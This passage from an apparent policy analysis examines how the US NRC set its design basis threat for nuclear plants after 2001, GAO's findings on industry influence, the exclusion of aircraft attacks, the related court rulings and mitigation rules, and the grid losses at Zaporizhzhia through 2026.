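When the staff sent out their draft in January 2003, they asked the industry what a private guard force could reasonably defend against, what specific defences would cost and how long they would take to install. NEI objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, to several weapons and to the violent insider.

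NEI argued that an attack with a bomb as large as the one in the draft was improbable, that the authorities would probably detect it, and that some sites did not own enough land to put barriers at the necessary distance. It was willing to accept a smaller bomb, and the staff then reduced the bomb to exactly the size NEI had proposed. The staff explained that terrorists had rarely used bombs as large as the one in the draft, and that including one would not be reasonable or practical. The second reason concerns the plants and their land rather than the attackers. One commissioner still preferred the larger bomb and suggested exempting the sites that had no room for the barriers, which would have kept the estimate of the threat separate from the question of which plants could meet it.

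NEI said that one proposed weapon would make the plants' existing bullet-resistant shielding obsolete, and that defending against another would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year after that. If those figures held for all 65 sites, the industry would have paid $65 million to $455 million initially and up to $130 million annually for that second weapon alone. The staff removed some of the weapons NEI had objected to, and gave reasons based on the threat. They noted that attackers had rarely used these weapons in armed assaults, or that terrorists had seldom used them even though they were widely available and violent criminals in the United States did use them.

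But the staff did keep one of the disputed weapons, which terrorists had used extensively around the world since the 1970s. They also kept the violent insider, although NEI estimated that defending against one would cost each site $2 million to $8 million for equipment and $5 million a year for personnel. Across 65 sites, personnel alone would cost $325 million a year. The commissioners later removed the weapon and weakened the insider requirement.

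NRC officials told GAO that the staff had based its changes on further analysis of intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, and that industry objections were not the sole basis for any of them. GAO replied that the staff had made changes the industry recommended even though the intelligence had not changed. It concluded that the process created the appearance of industry influence and raised the possibility that the influence was real. Danielle Brian, director of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, went further in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, treating the audit as confirmation that the industry's influence had been "inappropriate".

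GAO's more careful wording fits the evidence better. A staff member persuaded by an interested party's good argument leaves the same record as one who gives in to pressure. The matching bomb size looks like a concession to pressure, but the violent insider is evidence that the staff did not simply give in. The two explanations are hard to separate because the same people were interpreting intelligence and hearing about costs at the same time. The NRC normally does these things in sequence, but said it had deliberately combined them in 2003 to respond faster to the increased threat.

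### What a private force can reasonably face

The NRC (2003) announced the new profile as the "largest reasonable threat" that a regulated private guard force should have to defend against under existing law. This standard depends as much on what can reasonably be expected of the guards as on what attackers could do, so the commissioners can leave out a weapon that terrorists could plausibly use.

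The two weapons the commissioners removed are the clearest examples. The staff reported that one had been found in weapons caches inside the United States, although nobody had used it there, and that the other was readily available and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The memorandum recording the decision gave no reason for removing them. In written comments on their votes, one commissioner classed both as weapons of an enemy of the United States. Another agreed that their use had become more likely, but wanted the staff to work out whether private guards could reasonably defend against them. One commissioner voted to include both weapons, along with others that the staff had not recommended, and told GAO that the defence against one of them was affordable. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2006), testimony to a House subcommittee, the commissioners "used differing criteria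 and emphasized different factors". Because they had no agreed criteria, the result does not show whether the commission removed the weapons because of the law, the practical difficulty or the cost.

Cost seems to have affected what went into the profile, as with the vehicle barriers in 1993. Six weeks before the order, Meserve wrote to Markey that the NRC does not consider cost when it sets requirements that it judges necessary to protect the public, although it may use cost to choose between adequate alternatives. The staff had nevertheless asked the industry for cost figures, and the commissioners had a summary of them when they voted. They also ordered a study of what it would cost to defend against one of the weapons they had just removed. These facts are compatible with Meserve's statement only if the commissioners first decided, without regard to cost, how much protection was necessary,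 and they had no written criteria for that decision.

The words "under existing law" also mean that the limit can change when the law does. Private guards could not acquire some of the weapons available to guards at government sites, and the law on when they could use deadly force was less clear. In 2005 Congress let the NRC authorise heavier weapons, including machine guns, for some licensees. A better-armed guard force can reasonably be expected to face a stronger attacker, so the DBT could rise even if terrorists' abilities stayed the same.

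The commissioners also confirmed that a plant might get no specific warning of an attack, abandoning the assumption behind the 12-hour barrier plans of the 1980s. They said that guards do not have to "defeat" attackers in the sense of hunting them down, because that might require offensive tactics that the law forbids private forces to use. The NRC promised licensees a period of "regulatory stability" to adjust, but its staff were to keep assessing capabilities that the profile left out.

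Some limit of this kind is reasonable, and the IAEA's method has one too, but it matters whether the state is ready for threats above it. The commission assigned those threats mainly to the federal government, working with state and local police. Seven tabletop exercises in 2002 had brought in federal, state and local officials, and the FBI was writing a paper on how to retake a plant from terrorists. The Department of Homeland Security began reviewing security "outside the fence" in 2005 and had completed 14 reviews by that December. These are signs of preparation, but they do not measure how well the authorities would cope with the attackers the commissioners had left to them.

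### GAO's recommendations and what became of them

GAO made two recommendations about the profile and a third about improving mock attacks. First, it wanted a different office to collect comments from the industry, so that the threat assessment staff could finish their analysis without hearing what each defence would cost. Second, it wanted the commissioners to adopt explicit criteria for deciding which attackers count as enemies of the United States or are otherwise too much for a private force to defend against. The criteria were to list the relevant factors and explain how to weigh them.

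In its formal reply in June 2006, the NRC (2006) accepted the separation and reported that it had already moved the job of receiving comments to other branches. The threat assessment staff would give senior managers an initial assessment before anyone sought outside views. This dealt with the main fault in the 2003 process. Cost could still influence the commissioners' later decision, but GAO had never asked the NRC to prevent that.

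The NRC rejected the written criteria. It argued that the Atomic Energy Act and NRC regulations already bound the commissioners, that they had long experience of revising the DBT, and that "detailed prescriptive criteria" could restrict them unduly. It also said that the voting record and the accompanying memorandum explained their decisions well enough. GAO, which had read both, disagreed and said it was asking for general criteria or definitions to guide decisions, not a formula to dictate them.

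The NRC's worry has some merit, since criteria written after one kind of attack might not suit the next. But under the criteria GAO described, the commissioners could still have weighed cost or practicality differently in a new case, as long as they explained why. Published criteria would also have given the public a rare way to judge how the NRC makes these decisions, because the profile and the votes are secret.

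GAO nevertheless lists all three recommendations as "Closed - Implemented". For the one on criteria, it cites the March 2007 rule, in which the NRC published the general terms of the profile. GAO notes that the rule added cyber attacks and waterborne bombs, and clarified that the exclusion for enemy states covers attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. The clarification addresses a small part of the recommendation, but the additions do not explain how the commissioners should decide what is reasonable for a private force. On GAO's evidence, the NRC did not implement the recommendation it had refused.

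### The same material under two profiles

In May 2003, DOE, which writes its own DBTs for its nuclear sites, issued its first since the September 2001 attacks. GAO compared DOE's DBT for radiological sabotage with the NRC's and found the NRC's generally less demanding. Both agencies had used similar intelligence on terrorist cells to choose the number of attackers, and officials at both said that most terrorist vehicle bombs had been smaller than the one in the NRC's DBT. But DOE included weapons and other capabilities that the NRC did not, including some that NRC staff had considered and then removed. This suggests that the agencies disagreed more about what their sites should withstand than about what terrorists had done.

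Meserve gave Markey four reasons for the difference. The NRC's profiles are legal requirements for its licensees, while DOE uses its own for planning. Private guards have limited capabilities. DOE is mainly protecting nuclear weapons and the material for them, and a successful theft could do more harm than an attack on a reactor. The two agencies also have different protection goals and strategies. The argument about consequences is convincing for reactors, and DOE itself has a stricter profile for its weapons sites than for sites where the danger is sabotage. The argument about private guards is weaker, because DOE also hires contractors to guard many of its sites, as Meserve acknowledged. The more important difference seems to be the legal powers the government gives those contractors.

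None of this easily explains the treatment of the two fuel plants in Virginia and Tennessee. The NRC (2003) revised the plants' threat profile, which covers theft, on the same day as the reactors'. Both plants held highly enriched uranium, which thieves could use to make a bomb. According to POGO's *GAO Report*, the plants made fuel for the Navy and could together store 50 metric tons of the uranium, enough for thousands of weapons. POGO said the plants had to defend against about half as many attackers as DOE sites with the same material, and against less lethal weapons. These comparisons come from a critic because the official figures are classified.

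GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) confirmed that the two agencies had different profiles for this material. In 2000, the NRC had imposed extra requirements on its licensees because it thought that weapons-usable material in commercial hands should receive protection comparable to DOE's. The profiles diverged after September 2001. DOE drew on the Postulated Threat, a 2003 assessment that the Defense Intelligence Agency led and the NRC helped write. But the NRC considered that assessment inapplicable to commercial sites and kept its own profile within what it thought a private guard force could handle. The two agencies also had not fully shared classified information on how terrorists might misuse the material.

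GAO recommended a common profile for all sites with such material, and both agencies refused. In its reply, the NRC (2007) argued that the material comes in many forms, some more attractive to thieves than others, and that protection should depend on what someone could do with the material at a particular site. The NRC also described the Postulated Threat as a Defense Department product that did not represent the views of the intelligence agencies as a whole, and noted that the document warns against using it as the sole reason to change a security programme.

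The NRC's best argument is that a thief would find some forms of material much harder to turn into a weapon, so guarding all forms equally would be wasteful. This justifies varying the profile with the material, whichever agency is in charge, and DOE and the NRC could have written a common profile with several grades. It does not justify a lower standard for the same form and quantity of material just because a private company holds it. The limits of private guards do not justify a lower standard either, since a thief who found the NRC's plants easier to rob would still obtain material for a bomb. If those guards could not reasonably face the attackers that DOE expected, the government could have given them more powers, sent its own forces or moved the uranium.

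The difference in actual protection may have been smaller than the difference in requirements. DOE gave its sites until fiscal year 2006 to meet their May 2003 profile, according to GAO, while the NRC's reactor licensees had to meet theirs by October 2004. By 2007, state governments had also given guards at both fuel plants wider powers. But GAO found that DOE had better tools for testing its defences, including computer models and mock attacks, and was planning to move its material into fewer, better protected places.

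## Aircraft: left out of the profile, dealt with in other rules

Public Citizen's lawsuit over the April 2003 order became moot when the NRC agreed to revise the DBT by ordinary rulemaking. The Energy Policy Act of August 2005 then required the NRC to start such a rulemaking and to consider 12 factors in it. The NRC published its final rule in March 2007. The rule left out the deliberate crash of an airliner, the method of attack that had prompted the revision.

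### Twelve factors

The NRC went through Congress's list one item at a time.

| Factor in the 2005 Act | What the NRC did in 2007 |
|---|---|
| The events of 11 September 2001 | Added several modes of attack and attackers "willing to kill or be killed" |
| Physical, cyber, biochemical and other threats | Added cyber attack; kept incapacitating agents, which the old text already covered |
| Large numbers of attackers in coordinated teams | Added attacks by several groups through several entry points; kept the number secret |
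| Help from several employees | Stopped limiting inside help to one individual |
| Suicide attacks | Covered by "willing to kill or be killed" |
| Threats from water and air | Added boats and a waterborne bomb; left out aircraft |
| Large explosives and modern weapons | Loosened the wording on weapons |
| Sophisticated knowledge of the plant | Added attackers who know which equipment to destroy |
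| Fires, especially long ones | Left to separate orders on limiting damage |
| Attacks on shipments of spent fuel | Left to a separate order and a planned rule |
| Planning to protect the public after an attack | Left to emergency planning |
| Theft of nuclear material | Revised the theft DBT to match the sabotage one |

Congress had written that the NRC "shall consider" these factors, which the agency took to mean that it must think about each one without having to include it. The NRC left out fires because it saw a fire as a result of what an adversary does, not as a characteristic of the adversary. The DBT describes attackers, so preparations for damage belong in other rules. This reasoning helps to explain the agency's later decisions about aircraft.

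Most of the additions were already in force through the 2003 orders, and the NRC told licensees that they would not have to change their approved security plans. The only element it added between the proposal and the final rule was cyber attack, after a public commenter asked for it. The NRC defined this as the ability to exploit weaknesses in a site's computers to alter or destroy data and code, deny access, or stop the equipment that the computers control. Plants already had to address their cyber vulnerabilities under the February 2002 order.

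The NRC contradicted Lyman's account of the 1970s on suicide attacks. It said it had assumed since its first DBTs that attackers would be willing to die, and was only now writing this down. The old text mentioned "dedicated individuals", which is consistent with both accounts.

Small changes in wording gave the NRC more discretion. The old profile included weapons "up to and including" hand-held automatic weapons. The new one drops "up to and", so these weapons are now an example rather than an upper limit. The public text now sets few limits, and the actual limits are in the secret adversary characteristics documents, which the NRC can revise without a new rule as long as they stay within the public wording. Critics called this secret rulemaking, while the industry wanted the NRC to make the documents part of the rule so that licensees would have a say in any change. The NRC refused, arguing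 that the documents are only guidance.

### Nineteen attackers

Several commenters wanted plants to be able to defeat 19 attackers, the number of hijackers in September 2001. The NRC replied that the government's terrorism report for that year described four separate but coordinated hijackings. The NRC acknowledged that the FBI had counted them as one act by four coordinated teams.

The agency said it had used a statistical analysis of hundreds of terrorist attacks, including the few very large ones, to help choose its number. It had also looked separately at the few known attacks on protected facilities and at terrorists' manuals for armed assaults. This partly answers the objection that most known cells had not formed to storm a guarded site.

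But including the large attacks in the data may not have made much difference. If 297 attacks involved 5 people each and 3 involved 40, the average would be 5.35, compared with 5 without the large attacks. An agency would also choose 5 if it wanted to cover 99% of past attacks, but 40 if it wanted to cover all of them. The NRC did not say which statistic it used, so outsiders can't tell how much the large attacks affected its choice.

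### Why the NRC left aircraft out

The NRC left airliner attacks on nuclear plants out of the profile because of what it would take to stop one, but it did not deny that terrorists might carry one out. It said that its staff consider tactics that potential adversaries have used, discussed or trained for, and a hijacked airliner would easily have met that test.

It argues that shooting down an airliner requires military equipment such as ground-based missiles, which are the responsibility of the Department of Defense. Even a plant that had such weapons would need to identify the aircraft as hostile and get permission to fire in very little time, and it would have to avoid harming the people who live nearby. A private guard force cannot reasonably be expected to do this, so the attack is beyond the DBT by the NRC's standard.

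The NRC then divided the work into two "tracks". The military and the aviation authorities are responsible for preventing a crash, and the agency listed measures they had taken since 2001, such as reinforced cockpit doors, more air marshals and better passenger screening. Licensees are responsible for limiting the damage if prevention fails. The NRC had ordered them in February 2002 to prepare for this, and had since commissioned detailed engineering studies of a limited number of plants. For those plants, it saw little chance of a crash "both damaging the reactor core and releasing radioactivity" on a scale dangerous to the public. If a release did occur, there would be time to take countermeasures. The NRC concluded that the two tracks together gave the public adequate protection.

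The NRC's finding is about the chance of both core damage and a release, which is the chance of core damage multiplied by the chance that a damaged core leads to a release. For example, if a crash had a hypothetical 30% chance of damaging the core, and a damaged core had a 10% chance of releasing radioactivity, the combined chance would be 3%. The finding could therefore be true even if a crash had a substantial chance of wrecking the reactor.

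The NRC had less evidence about prevention. In March 2006 it held a tabletop exercise on an aircraft attack with the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the military. The NRC said the exercise confirmed who was responsible for what and clarified how the agencies would communicate. This was useful, but the exercise did not estimate how often hijackers would get through.

Commenters had also asked the NRC to draw a clear line between a licensee's responsibility and the government's. The agency answered that a fixed boundary was "neither possible nor desirable" and that it preferred to coordinate everyone's plans. It expected guards who met an attacker beyond the DBT to keep fighting, with "a graded reduction in effectiveness". That is plausible for a slightly larger team of gunmen, but the reduction need not be gradual, since the invented plant's score collapsed when its wall fell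 a little faster. Guards with rifles would be ineffective against an airliner from the start.

### The case for shields

The Committee to Bridge the Gap petitioned the NRC in 2004 to require shields it called "beamhenges", rings of steel I-beams linked by cables. They would stand far enough from the important buildings to break up an aircraft before it reached them. Of the 919 comments on the proposed rule, about 820 asked the NRC to consider this idea or a similar barrier.

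Public Citizen, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace and the State of New York challenged the final rule in court. In its reply brief, Public Citizen pointed out that the NRC's main reason for leaving out aircraft applied only to active defences. The law does not stop a plant from putting up steel barriers, even if it stops the plant from owning missiles. The NRC had already required every plant to install barriers against trucks.

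The objection exposes a gap between the NRC's two tracks. One operates before the aircraft arrives and the other after it hits, while a shield would work in between. The NRC answered that existing measures were sufficient, so plants didn't need a shield. That answer depends heavily on engineering studies that outsiders could not read. The petitioners' case was also incomplete, because a shield is worth building only if it would stop a large jet, and the NRC's notice contains no engineering evidence on whether it would.

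The other main argument was about cost. In its opening brief, Public Citizen argued that the NRC had never explained how it decides what a private force can reasonably face, and that the standard was really a way to limit cost, which the law forbids the NRC to consider when it decides how much protection is adequate. The agency denied this, as Meserve had in 2003, although it said cost could play a part in the secret guidance.

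### The court's ruling

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the challenge by two votes to one in *Public Citizen v. NRC* in July 2009. Judge Cynthia Hall wrote the majority opinion. The court could overturn the rule only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", for instance because the NRC had ignored an important part of the problem or given an explanation that contradicted its own evidence. The judges did not decide whether a reactor would survive a crash.

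The majority first accepted the private-force standard as an elaboration of what the NRC had always done. It then held that an aircraft differs in kind from a gunman or a truck. Guards can fight attackers who use a vehicle to get into a plant, but an aircraft is itself the weapon, more like a missile, and leaves no crew to fight. Once the NRC had reasonably placed aircraft outside the DBT, it did not have to consider shields in the same rulemaking.

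Hall also found it "not implausible" that other agencies would prevent most attacks and that mitigation would probably prevent serious harm from the rest. Quoting an earlier case, she wrote that relying on another agency to deal with a risk is not the same as ignoring it. The first item on Congress's list was the events of September 2001, so Congress could hardly have meant the list as a set of threats to copy into the rule.

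The petitioners' comparison with truck barriers was harder to answer. A suicide bomber in a truck leaves nobody to fight either, and the barrier at the perimeter stops the truck. The majority replied that the NRC had adopted the 1994 barriers out of prudence, beyond what adequate protection required, so this precedent did not oblige it to require barriers against aircraft. But in the 2007 rule, the NRC declared the whole revised DBT, including the vehicle bomb, necessary for adequate protection, so truck barriers were no longer optional by the time of the lawsuit. Hall argued more convincingly in a footnote that there are far fewer aircraft than trucks, and that federal agencies monitor the sky, whereas nobody can monitor every road.

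In a partial dissent from Hall's opinion, Judge Sidney Thomas accepted the private-force standard but would have ruled against the NRC on aircraft. He wrote that all the studies in the record, apart from those the NRC cited, warned that some plants might not withstand a crash. One of them, from Argonne National Laboratory in 1982, described a sequence that could end in "serious damage if not total meltdown". In his view, the NRC had neither rebutted nor mentioned these studies. It had not offered its own reassuring studies to the judges for private review, even with sensitive parts removed. Thomas also asked why the NRC feared a truck bomb but not an airliner.

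The NRC could probably have answered some of this criticism. Of the six studies that Thomas cited, four were older than the 2002 order and so could not have considered its measures, and a fifth was about German plants. The sixth, a 2006 report by the National Academy of Sciences, was about stored spent fuel, and the NRC did say in the 2007 rule that plants were adopting measures the Academy had recommended. A warning about core damage also does not contradict a finding about damage and release together. But an agency has to give such answers in its rule, and apart from its remark on the Academy's report, the NRC had not. The dissent is more convincing than the majority on the quality of the NRC's explanation, but neither opinion offers much evidence on whether the NRC was right about the plants, because the judges had not seen the studies that would settle it.

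### Planning for damage instead of attackers

Part B.5.b of the February 2002 order required every licensee to work out what would happen if explosions or fire destroyed a large area of the plant. Licensees then had to find ways to maintain or restore cooling of the reactor core, the containment (the sealed structure around the reactor) and the spent fuel pool, using resources they already had or could readily obtain.

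Planners usually start with an attacker, but under B.5.b they start with a wrecked part of the plant and ask how the staff would cope. They don't have to predict whether an airliner, a bomb or an accident caused the damage, so the plans may also help against attackers nobody has thought of.

Inspections in 2002 and 2003 and further studies showed that the first attempts differed significantly between plants. The NRC wrote more guidance, asked plants to adopt by the end of August 2005 any additional strategies that applied to them, and inspected each plant that year. It still had to order further measures in June 2006. According to CRS, the NRC approved a permanent regulation on 17 December 2008, along with a requirement that plants have procedures for responding to a warning of an aircraft threat. The mitigation requirement became 10 CFR 50.54(hh)(2).

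The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) moved the requirement to a new section, 10 CFR 50.155, and combined it with measures the agency had ordered against extreme natural events after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The NRC said it intended no substantive change to the older requirement, which is now in paragraph (b)(2). The current text, in eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*, requires licensees to have guidelines for firefighting, limiting damage to the fuel and minimising any release of radioactivity, and to train their staff to use them.

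Paragraph (b)(2) has no numerical pass mark, and the public text does not say how large an area planners should assume is lost. The section sets standards for the capacity and protection of equipment kept for natural disasters, but they do not cover equipment for explosions and fires. Licensees may change how they comply without asking the NRC if they first show that they still meet the requirements and document the change.

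Mitigation also depends on staff being able to do the work. A crash kills the attackers, so surviving staff can start as soon as the fire allows, but gunmen who had overpowered the guards might still be in the building and could shoot anyone trying to connect a pump. The plans are therefore likely to work better against an aircraft than against a team of 19, although both are beyond the design basis if the secret number of attackers is below 19.

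At the invented plant from earlier, attackers outside the profile could succeed in up to 20% of all attempts. Mitigation would not change that figure, but if it prevented a release in half of those cases, at most 10% of all attempts would end in a release caused by such attackers.

### The aircraft rule for new reactors

The NRC went further for reactors not yet built. *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009) required designers to analyse the impact of a large commercial aircraft and add whatever features the analysis showed to be necessary. The rule, 10 CFR 50.150, appeared six weeks before the Ninth Circuit's decision. Under the 2007 proposal, designers only had to avoid or mitigate the effects "to the extent practicable", but the final rule has definite acceptance criteria.

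The current text, in eCFR's *Aircraft impact assessment*, has two conditions, and a design must meet both with reduced use of operator actions:

- The reactor core remains cooled, or the containment remains intact.
- Cooling of the spent fuel continues, or the spent fuel pool keeps its integrity.

A design may therefore lose core cooling and still pass if its containment holds. If it loses both, it fails even if the pool survives. The main difference from the mitigation plans is the wording about operators, which requires much of the protection to come from the building and its equipment and less from what staff do during the emergency.

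Designers have to assume a crash by an airliner of a type used for long-distance flights in the United States, carrying a typical fuel load. They choose the speed and angle by considering how well experienced and inexperienced pilots could control such an aircraft close to the ground. The regulation calls this a "beyond-design-basis impact", but in practice it is another fixed threat, limited to one type of aircraft and one impact. Passing does not necessarily show that a design could survive two crashes or a small drone carrying explosives.

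Designers do not have to send the NRC the assessment. As the NRC explained in its response to comments, an application need only describe the relevant features and how they meet the criteria. The agency checks the assessments through a separate programme, which it describes in *Aircraft Impact Assessment (AIA) Inspections*.

### Were aircraft left unassessed?

The NRC left aircraft out of the profile but still examined the threat. It calculated what a crash would do to several plants, ordered measures at all of them and inspected the results. Its staff also ran an exercise with each licensee on how to respond to an imminent air attack.

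The NRC also analysed an airliner hitting four representative types of dry storage cask for spent fuel and found a significant release highly unlikely. *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011) recounts that the NRC considered the impact of a large aircraft in its environmental review of the spent fuel store at Diablo Canyon in California. The court that decided that case had ruled in 2006 that the NRC should consider the environmental effects of terrorism when it licensed such a store.

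| | Reactors from before the 2009 rule | New designs covered by the 2009 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Must guards be able to stop an airliner? | No | No |
| Must the plant have plans for losing large areas to explosion or fire? | Yes | Yes, once it has a licence to operate |
| Must the design itself cope with an airliner? | No | Yes, under the two acceptance criteria |
| Main evidence about a crash | NRC studies of a limited number of plants | The designer's own assessment, which NRC inspectors may examine |

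All of this work starts at or shortly before impact. The exercises could test whether staff knew what to do after a warning, but not how they would manage with burning fuel in the turbine hall and colleagues missing. No plant has had to demonstrate its defence against an aircraft as it does against gunmen, in a mock attack by an opposing team. The NRC has good reason not to require this, since nobody can stage a realistic crash. But the conclusion that a radioactive release is unlikely comes from calculations, and those for existing reactors covered only some of them.

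Aircraft were also more likely than most threats outside the profile to be dealt with in other rules. Almost everybody had seen the September 11 attacks, Congress had named air-based threats in a statute, and hundreds of people had written to the NRC about them. The general plans for explosions and fires would help against a less famous threat outside the profile, but that threat might never get engineering studies of its own.

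### The rules in 2026

The rule for new reactors may soon expire. The NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2026), published on 8 April, gave 10 CFR 50.150 an expiry date of 8 April 2027. The agency can extend the date by up to five years at a time, after asking the public about the section's costs and benefits. Section 50.150 was still in force in July 2026, as was the mitigation duty in 10 CFR 50.155(b)(2), which has no expiry date.

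The NRC was carrying out Executive Order 14270, which tells agencies to put expiry dates on many energy regulations. The order exempts rules that form part of a licensing system, and the NRC acknowledged that the aircraft rule was one of these. It included the rule anyway because it considered the rule outdated. The NRC first tried to make the change in December 2025, withdrew it after objections from two state agencies, an academic organisation and three private citizens, and then adopted the same change in April.

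The agency's legal position is sound because it said in 2009 that the aircraft rule went beyond adequate protection. It may therefore drop the rule without showing that something else provides the same benefit. Its other reasons vary in strength.

The NRC argued that 10 CFR 50.155 already covers fires and explosions from an aircraft. Commenters replied that the mitigation plans under that section deal with the aftermath and don't change the plant's design, and the NRC conceded that the two sections have "slightly different objectives". The difference seems more than slight, since the aircraft rule was supposed to make plants less dependent on the kind of emergency work that the mitigation plans call for.

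The NRC also said that better security at aviation facilities and hardened cockpits had made hijackings much less likely since 2009. But its own 2007 rule had listed reinforced cockpit doors among the improvements already made, so the doors cannot be the reason that a rule that was worthwhile in 2009 no longer is.

Its argument about cost is more serious. The 2009 analysis assumed large reactors with heavy containments that would already withstand a crash fairly well, so most of the expected cost was for the analysis and the NRC's review of it. Many of today's applicants propose small or unconventional reactors that may not have such a containment. Protecting these against an airliner could cost much more, and the NRC thinks their smaller size and passive safety features at least partly make up for the weaker structure.

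That may well be true of some designs. Part 53, a new set of licensing rules, omits the aircraft requirement and instead requires applicants to carry out a comprehensive risk assessment that covers external hazards. All applicants must still consider accidental crashes, but the chance of an accident depends on factors such as nearby airports and flight paths, while a hijacker can fly to any plant.

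The NRC has promised a full cost-benefit analysis before it removes the rule, but under the wording it adopted, the rule lapses automatically unless the agency acts. In 2009, the agency said the rule's main benefit was an "improvement in knowledge" of how a new reactor would withstand hazards such as a deliberate crash. That knowledge is most valuable for designs without a heavy containment, because their performance is the hardest to predict. If the rule lapses, designers could still study the question but would no longer have to.

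## Attacks by states, and drones

The NRC left airliners out of the profile because private guards cannot stop them. An older NRC rule, *§ 50.13 Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, leaves out some attackers because of who they are. A company applying for a reactor licence does not have to provide "design features or other measures" specifically to protect against attacks by these enemies. The NRC's *§ 52.10 Attacks and destructive acts* extends the exclusion to new reactor designs. In both rules, the enemy may be "a foreign government or other person".

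### Who counts as an enemy

The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC existed, adopted the rule in 1967. NRC officials told GAO that it was meant to address a possible Cuban attack on a nuclear plant in Florida. The Cuban missile crisis had happened five years earlier, and Florida Power & Light was building two reactors at Turkey Point, on the coast south of Miami. Siegel, who had intervened in that plant's licensing, challenged the rule in court, and a federal appeals court upheld it in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). The court found no sign that Congress had meant power companies to protect their reactors against an enemy's weapons.

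Without the rule, opponents of any plant could demand that the applicant show what would happen if a missile hit it, and an honest answer would rarely be reassuring. The rule excludes only measures whose specific purpose is to resist an enemy. Licensees still need strong containments and emergency generators, which are meant for accidents but would also help in a war.

The words "or other person" could easily cover a terrorist group. Al Qaeda had declared war on the United States in the 1990s, so after September 2001 a licensee could have argued that defending plants against it was the government's job. But according to GAO, when the NRC revised the DBT in April 2003, it did not use the exclusion to exempt plants from defending against al Qaeda, and relied instead on the limits of a private guard force. The industry, however, objected that some characteristics in the draft profile were typical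 of an enemy of the United States.

By 2007 the NRC had tied the exclusion to attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. This test is easier to apply than one based on who sent the attackers, which guards cannot know at the time and governments may dispute for months. But it depends on armies having weapons that nobody else can get, and drones have made that less true.

### Zaporizhzhia since March 2022

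The Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine has six reactors and is the largest in Europe. Russian forces seized it in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, as Al-Monitor's *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026) recounts. They arrived at night with armoured vehicles, and a training building caught fire during the battle. No operator's threat profile includes an army. Under the IAEA's division of responsibility, the state is responsible for stopping one, and Ukraine was already fighting the Russian army on several fronts.

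The seizure fits neither of the goals in the NRC's profiles, sabotage and theft. Russia kept the plant rather than wrecking the reactors or carrying off the fuel. A profile would treat the attack as lasting minutes or hours, but it has turned into an occupation of more than four and a half years. Someone still has to cool the fuel after the guards have lost, but the scoring method from the worked example does not cover that period.

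The people who do that work are in danger. In July 2026, the IAEA condemned the reported killing of the plant's chief engineer (World Nuclear News, *IAEA condemns reported killing of chief engineer at Zaporizhzhia NPP*, 2026). On 9 November, a drone killed an electrician on his way to work. Russia's nuclear corporation Rosatom blamed Ukraine, while the IAEA named no attacker (Katola, *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work*, 2026).

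### Losing the grid 28 times

None of the six reactors is generating electricity, but their fuel still gives off heat, so the plant needs power for its cooling pumps. Before the war it had ten external power lines, four at 750 kilovolts and six at 330, according to the IAEA's *Update 343*. Since 24 March 2026 it has had at most one, a 330-kilovolt line called Ferosplavna-1. The last 750-kilovolt line is damaged where it crosses the Dnipro river, which the IAEA's *Update 346* (2026) identifies as the front line.

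The plant has been losing all external power much more often, with ten losses in about the first 43 months of the war and 18 in the next 14. The tenth was on 23 September 2025, according to Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2025). The 15th was on 26 April 2026 and lasted about an hour, according to the IAEA's *Update 348* (2026). The 28th began on 25 November.

World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that four of the plant's 19 emergency diesel generators started automatically in November. Staff later shut down two of them and turned off the site's heating to save fuel. They also stopped every pump that removes heat from the reactors, leaving only the pumps for the spent fuel pools at units 1 and 6 running. The coolant was still within its normal temperature limits but getting warmer, so staff would have to restart the reactor pumps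 from time to time.

They could do this only because all six reactors were in cold shutdown. A reactor that has been off for years gives off far less heat than one that stopped an hour ago, so a plant that had been running at full power would have had much less time.

In the first days of the outage, the IAEA estimated that the plant had enough diesel to run two generators for more than ten days. The outage lasted ten and a half days. According to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026), staff reported on 1 December that 100 tonnes of fuel had arrived, apparently the first delivery since March. The IAEA's estimate was a minimum, so the generators might have lasted without that delivery, but the margin was uncomfortably small.

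The IAEA has no troops and cannot give orders to either side. It keeps experts at Ukraine's nuclear plants, inspects the electrical substations that supply them, and negotiates local ceasefires so that crews can mend power lines. The ninth such ceasefire began on the morning of 5 December 2026. Xinhua's *Ceasefire begins to restore external power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026) quotes the head of Rosatom as saying that Russian operators and Ukrainian specialists worked on the repair together. Power returned to the Zaporizhzhia plant that evening, as both its Russian-controlled management (New Vision's *Russia says power to Ukraine nuclear plant restored after truce*, 2026) and Ukraine's state operator (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant reconnects to Ukraine's power grid*, 2026) confirmed.

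An earlier truce, which began on 5 June to allow repairs to the 750-kilovolt line, went worse. Xinhua's *IAEA chief calls for restraint, adherence to ceasefire near Zaporizhzhia* (2026) reported that Russian soldiers were injured while clearing mines that day. Rosatom also accused Ukraine of drone strikes that hurt three engineers. Ukraine said it remained committed to the ceasefire. The line was still out of service in December 2026, so the plant again depended on a single line that had already failed repeatedly. Shakhova's *Ukraine faces rising nuclear accident risk this winter, regulators warn* (2026) reported that nuclear regulators from 38 countries had warned in mid-November that the risk of an accident in Ukraine was rising.

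So far the generators, the long shutdown and the staff have prevented an accident at Zaporizhzhia. Designers install such generators because grids fail in storms, and they work just as well when an army cuts the line. The American mitigation plans also apply regardless of the cause. But unlike a storm, the war that damaged Zaporizhzhia has continued, and both repairs and fuel deliveries need the consent of two armies. A plan that assumes outside help within a few days could fail there even if all the equipment worked.

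### Chernobyl and Barakah

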